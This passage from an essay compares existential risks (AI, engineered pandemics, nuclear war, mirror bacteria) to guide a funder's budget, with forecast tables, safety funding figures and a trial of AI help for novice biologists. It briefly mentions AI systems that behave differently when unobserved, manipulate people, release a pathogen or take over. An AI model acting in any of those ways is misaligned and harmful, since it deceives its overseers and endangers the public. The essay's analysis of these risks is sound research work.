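The experts' 1% for engineered pathogens comes from *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post that lists the tournament's results. The expert columns use the superforecasters' figure for natural hazards, but even a figure ten times higher would give these hazards less than 1% of the money. These columns draw on only 29 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts, and Williams reports that just 7 of the 14 biorisk experts answered the survey after the tournament.

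The superforecasters' estimate for AI is 26 times lower than Ord's, yet AI's share rises slightly. Nuclear war replaces pandemics in second place.

AI's share looks more stable than it is. The rule uses only the ratios between risks, and the superforecasters' lower estimate for AI is offset by their estimate for engineered pandemics, which is more than 300 times lower than Ord's. A funder who used the superforecasters' figure for AI and Ord's figures for the other three risks would give AI 10% and pandemics 87%. If she used Ord's figure for AI and the superforecasters' for the rest, she would give AI 99%. The estimate for pandemics therefore matters about as much as the estimate for AI, even though Ord's total depends on it much less. Few people would probably combine the estimates this way, because those who give high estimates for one risk tend to give high estimates for the others.

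### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

The columns measure different things. Ord's estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe, while the tournament's cover only extinction and a slightly shorter period.

The choice of outcome can affect the allocation more than the choice of forecaster. If the funder wants to prevent catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, nuclear war gets 57% of the money, AI 31% and engineered pathogens 11% under the superforecasters' medians. Under the experts' medians, AI still comes first with 52%, but nuclear war gets 35%.

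Existential catastrophe lies between these two outcomes. This comparison assumes that the same proportion of survivable catastrophes ends in permanent collapse, whatever their cause. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war and AI pose equal existential risk if that proportion is about 14%. At 2%, AI's share is still 69% and nuclear war's is 26%. The comparison slightly understates the risk from AI because it leaves out a permanent takeover that nearly everyone survives.

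### When AI loses first place

The proportionality rule gives size and tractability equal weight. If AI is a given number of times larger than a rival risk, it loses first place when the rival is at least that many times more tractable. AI also loses first place if the AI estimate is divided by that number and the other estimates stay the same.

| Rival | Ord | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
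|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3 times | 38 times | 3 times |
| Nuclear war | 100 times | 5 times | 5.5 times |
| Natural hazards | 1,000 times | 88 times | 700 times |

A factor of three is small, because the critics of *The Precipice* thought pandemics might well be three times as tractable as AI, and Ord allowed for a factor of three in each estimate. A factor of five is also small, because nobody has measured the tractability of AI or nuclear risk. How fast returns diminish doesn't affect which risk ranks first, provided the rate is the same for every risk.

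AI's lead over nuclear war may be smaller than the superforecasters' medians imply. Hadshar reports an estimate of 0.088% for AI from the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers. Using that figure and leaving the other medians unchanged would give AI 50% of the money and nuclear war 42%. But that group's estimate for nuclear war was probably below the median too.

Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a prior expectation, can also move AI out of first place. The prior in the earlier worked example has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. With that prior, if Ord's 3.3% estimate for pandemics has an error of one order of magnitude, its corrected mean is 1.6%. The corrected mean of his 10% estimate for AI is lower than that if its error is greater than about 1.45 orders of magnitude. With a prior median of one in a million,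 AI falls below pandemics if its error is greater than about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

If the two estimates are equally noisy, AI still ranks first, but by less. When both have an error of one order of magnitude, AI's corrected mean is only twice that of pandemics, so pandemics would rank equally if they were twice as tractable. I doubt that the pandemic estimate is better grounded than the AI estimate. Ord and the superforecasters disagree by a much larger factor about pandemics than about AI, and specialists have disagreed by seven orders of magnitude about accidents with a single kind of virus.

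With the same prior, nuclear war never overtakes AI, however unreliable the AI estimate is. The prior alone has a mean of about 0.22%, which is higher than the corrected mean for nuclear war, 0.15%. Nuclear war ranks ahead only under a different prior, such as titotal's power law.

### Current spending and staff

To decide where her next dollar should go, the funder also needs to know what others already spend.

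The most detailed recent funding figures are for AI. The grants listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Some grants appear twice because one funder gives money to another, and many entries are best guesses. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and gets only $220 million for 2025. Neither source includes AI companies' own safety spending.

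Staff numbers have grown more slowly. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 do technical research, and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. Readers objected that the count omits many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. It also includes some people who work on other things. An employee of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

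Spending on the other risks is harder to add up. Governments pay for much of the work on pandemics and nuclear war through their health and defence budgets, and how much of that work reduces existential risk is a matter of judgement. But the funder can work out how low that spending would have to be for her next dollar to be better spent on another risk. The table assumes logarithmic returns and equal tractability.

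| A dollar does more good here than on AI if others spend less than: | Ord | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, 2025 | $185 million | $15 million | $185 million |
| Engineered pandemics, 2026 | $600 million | $47 million | $600 million |
| Nuclear war, 2025 | $5.5 million | $108 million | $102 million |
| Nuclear war, 2026 | $18 million | $350 million | $330 million |

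If AI funding grows at the rate forecast in the bulletin, all these thresholds more than triple in a year. If others spend $200 million a year on nuclear risk, then on either set of tournament figures AI was the better choice in 2025 and nuclear war is the better choice in 2026, even though the probability estimates have not changed.

The shift could become much larger. In Chuzeville's central scenario, yearly funding for AI safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can sell their shares. The field could use only about $920 million of that well in the first year. The scenario is not a forecast, and its 2027 figure is already far below what the bulletin expects for 2026. Still, a funder who prefers AI today has good reason to recheck the funding amounts each year, which takes far less work than refining the probabilities.

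The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned similarly. Hadshar reports that they divided up three imaginary budgets: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of each budget, except that the superforecasters afterwards gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more in total, but that AI was more neglected.

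### What could narrow the estimate for AI

Three unknowns account for much of the uncertainty about AI: how soon very capable systems arrive, how hard it is to make them do what people intend, and whether warnings come early enough to act on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the first one matters. These are the median estimates for extinction caused by AI, except in the rows that assume AGI, where the question was about human extinction with no cause specified.

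| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 closed only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but extending the forecast period from 2100 to 2200 closed much more. If these medians reflect what typical members believed, the superforecasters expected about two thirds of the danger to come after 2100, and the experts only about a seventh. *The extinction tournament*, a commentary on the results, attributes the disagreement mainly to whether AGI would cause a catastrophe at all, but the answers for 2200 suggest that much of it is about how soon after AGI a catastrophe would happen. Only 23 experts answered these questions, so the ratios are rough.

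Trends in AI capabilities bear most directly on timing. They can change a forecast a lot, as they did on Metaculus, where the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year after summer 2022. If the superforecasters had raised their 2.13% estimate by the same factor, it would be about 5%, and AI would overtake nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. But when the tournament's organisers asked a few participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to revise their answers, most didn't.

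Capability trends are a poor way to find out which side is right about AI risk. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030, and the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. When two people predict the same result, seeing that result gives no reason to trust one over the other.

Tests of how models behave provide evidence about the second unknown, the difficulty of alignment. A test might check whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is watching. The field growth analysis counts 620 people in technical safety, about 100 of whom work at the three organisations it lists under evaluations: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research.

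Such a test is useful to a funder only if it is much more likely to find worrying behaviour when the risk is high than when it is low. Suppose she thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be Ord's 10% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, accepts Ord's 3.3% for pandemics, and can fund only one. Her average estimate for AI is 5.2%, so she chooses AI. Knowing the true AI risk would improve her choice by 28% on average. Now suppose a test would find worrying behaviour 60% of the time if the risk is 10%, and 20% of the time if it is 0.38%. If the test finds nothing, her average estimate falls to 3.6%, which is still above 3.3%. She would fund AI whatever the result, so the test has no value for this choice. If the test would instead find worrying behaviour 80% of the time when the risk is 10%, finding nothing would lower her average estimate to 2.3% and she would switch to pandemics. That test would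 improve her choice by about 10% on average.

Even if a test won't help the funder decide where to put her money, it may be worth running to find faults that engineers can fix.

Whether there are warnings before an AI catastrophe depends partly on the order in which AI systems gain abilities. A system that understands its own situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would alert everyone else. A system with one very dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, might do great harm before it understands much about the world, so the catastrophe itself could be the first warning. Researchers who track these abilities separately could learn which order is more likely, but they can't learn in advance whether governments and companies will act on a warning.

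The remaining option is to look for questions that sceptics and worriers disagree on and that will have answers soon. The tournament was not well suited to this. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have focused on when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament.

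The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worriers was designed to find such questions, and the standing panel of experts now gives regular forecasts that people can check. This kind of research is probably the cheapest of the three. It may also be the most useful for a funder's estimate, because she can learn from it which capability trends and model tests are worth watching.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

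For engineered pandemics, one important unknown is whether AI lets people without training do work that used to require an expert. AI models do very well on written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched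 off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 out of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 out of 76 in the group without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also got at least as far as the others at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were weakest at choosing DNA fragments and reagents, where they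 often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the core tasks. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that, according to the standard formula.

Suppose that a third of Ord's 3.3% comes from people who would need this kind of help, and that he made no allowance for AI. Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.3-fold increase for the core tasks, with an upper limit of about 2.4. A 1.3-fold increase would raise the share of the budget for pandemics from 25% to 27%, and a 2.4-fold increase would raise it to 32%, which is still below the share for AI.

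The result applies to the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the second half of the trial, and both are now more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, where participants most needed better answers. People are also getting better at using AI. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial also doesn't cover trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's errors.

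A funder who is nearly indifferent between AI and pandemics would do well to pay for a repeat of the trial with current models. It would measure something that already exists and would take months rather than decades. The first trial also showed how far informed guesses can be from the result. Forecasters expected more than twice as many successes with AI as without it, and they were wrong about the direction of the difference on the main measure.

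The method wouldn't settle how dangerous engineered pandemics are. According to Williams, biorisk experts and superforecasters in a tournament gave fairly similar forecasts for particular routes, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, though their extinction estimates differ by a factor of about 100. Either some of them didn't connect their overall estimate with their forecasts for the routes, or the experts were worried about routes that the tournament didn't ask about.

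### Mirror bacteria

The asteroid survey lowered an estimate. With mirror bacteria, study did the opposite.

Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make them yet, and for years biologists discussed the idea mainly as an interesting goal for synthetic biology.

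In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. The scientists argued that immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to respond to mirror ones. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists called on researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and on funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

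A ranking of speculative dangers can put a new one near the top by mistake, and titotal uses mirror bacteria to introduce a model of how this happens. But in the case of mirror bacteria, specialists in several fields examined particular mechanisms, and some reached a conclusion that went against their own research plans. Their work is better evidence than another round of probability guesses.

The analysis also took few resources and had a clear use. If it raised a funder's estimate of the existential risk from mirror bacteria from one in a million to one in a thousand, that risk would match the one for nuclear war in Ord's table. It would probably also be much easier to reduce, because making mirror bacteria would take years of deliberate work that a small number of laboratories and funders can decline to do or support.

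### Where AI and pandemics overlap

A person might use an AI model to design a pathogen, or an AI system might release one itself. It isn't clear whether either belongs under AI or under engineered pandemics. Williams suggests that biorisk experts may have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen when they gave their high overall estimates. The tournament's forecasters also named biological weapons among the ways AI could cause extinction, so some of them may have counted the same event under both headings.

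Moving such cases from one row to the other changes the shares without changing the danger. If one percentage point of Ord's 3.3% for pandemics belongs under AI, AI's share rises from 74% to 82% and the share for pandemics falls from 25% to 17%.

The funder can avoid the problem by comparing safety measures instead of rows. Suppose one percentage point of Ord's 10% for AI comes from engineered pathogens, and he didn't also count it under pandemics. A programme that stops a tenth of all engineered pandemics, whether people or AI start them, then removes 0.43 points of risk. Using the pandemic row alone, she would credit it with only 0.33. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, better protective equipment and early detection could all reduce risk in both rows. So could a safeguard that stops AI models from giving dangerous biological advice, and she should count both reductions.

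### Nuclear war, climate change and unknown risks

A funder who gives equal weight to Ord, the superforecasters and the experts could average their estimates in two ways. If she treats them as three scenarios and averages the risks, AI gets 72%, pandemics 24%, nuclear war 4% and natural hazards 0.1%. Ord's estimates dominate this average because they are the highest. If she treats the three as forecasters with similar evidence and uses the geometric mean of odds, the shares are 82%, 12%, 6% and 0.2%. With either method, nuclear war gets several times the 0.7% it would get from Ord's figures alone.

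A study of the size of a risk may also be most likely to change a decision when the risk is nuclear war. The superforecasters' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe was 4% and the experts' was 8%, but the experts' median for extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the two groups may disagree less about the chance of a war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Forecasters doubted that soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from bombs. Some also suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had made their models too alarming, though others couldn't tell whether the campaigning or the alarming models came first.

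How much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up are physical questions, so research can make progress on them without predicting what governments will do. Suppose the funder accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and thinks the nuclear risk is equally likely to be 0.074% or 0.55%. She would choose AI today. If a study could show which nuclear figure was right, her choice would be 22% better on average. If she could split the money between the two causes, knowing the right figure would still be worth about 8% of her budget. A real study would be worth less, since it couldn't settle everything that divides the two groups. Such a study would be worth almost nothing to someone who accepts Ord's 10% for AI.

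Ord's table lists the same existential risk for climate change as for nuclear war, though he now thinks the climate risk is lower than he thought then. Governments and companies already spend far more on climate than anyone spends on the other risks here, so another dollar for the field as a whole would do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. A small grant to study the most extreme outcomes might do more.

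Unknown risks are the hardest to budget for. Unforeseen anthropogenic risks would get 20% of the money if they were added to the other four risks at Ord's estimate of 3.3%. In the tournament, the experts' estimates for separate causes of extinction add up to about 4.6%, while their estimate for extinction from any cause is 6%. That would leave about a quarter of the total unexplained, compared with more than half for the superforecasters. Because these estimates are medians, the gaps are only weak evidence about unlisted dangers.

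Nobody can work directly on a danger that nobody has thought of, but money can fund general resilience and people who look for new dangers. If this work is a tenth as tractable as work on the named risks, its share falls from 20% to about 2.4%. A tenth may be too low for the search itself, since a few dozen scientists identified a possible catastrophe from mirror bacteria while it was still at least a decade away.
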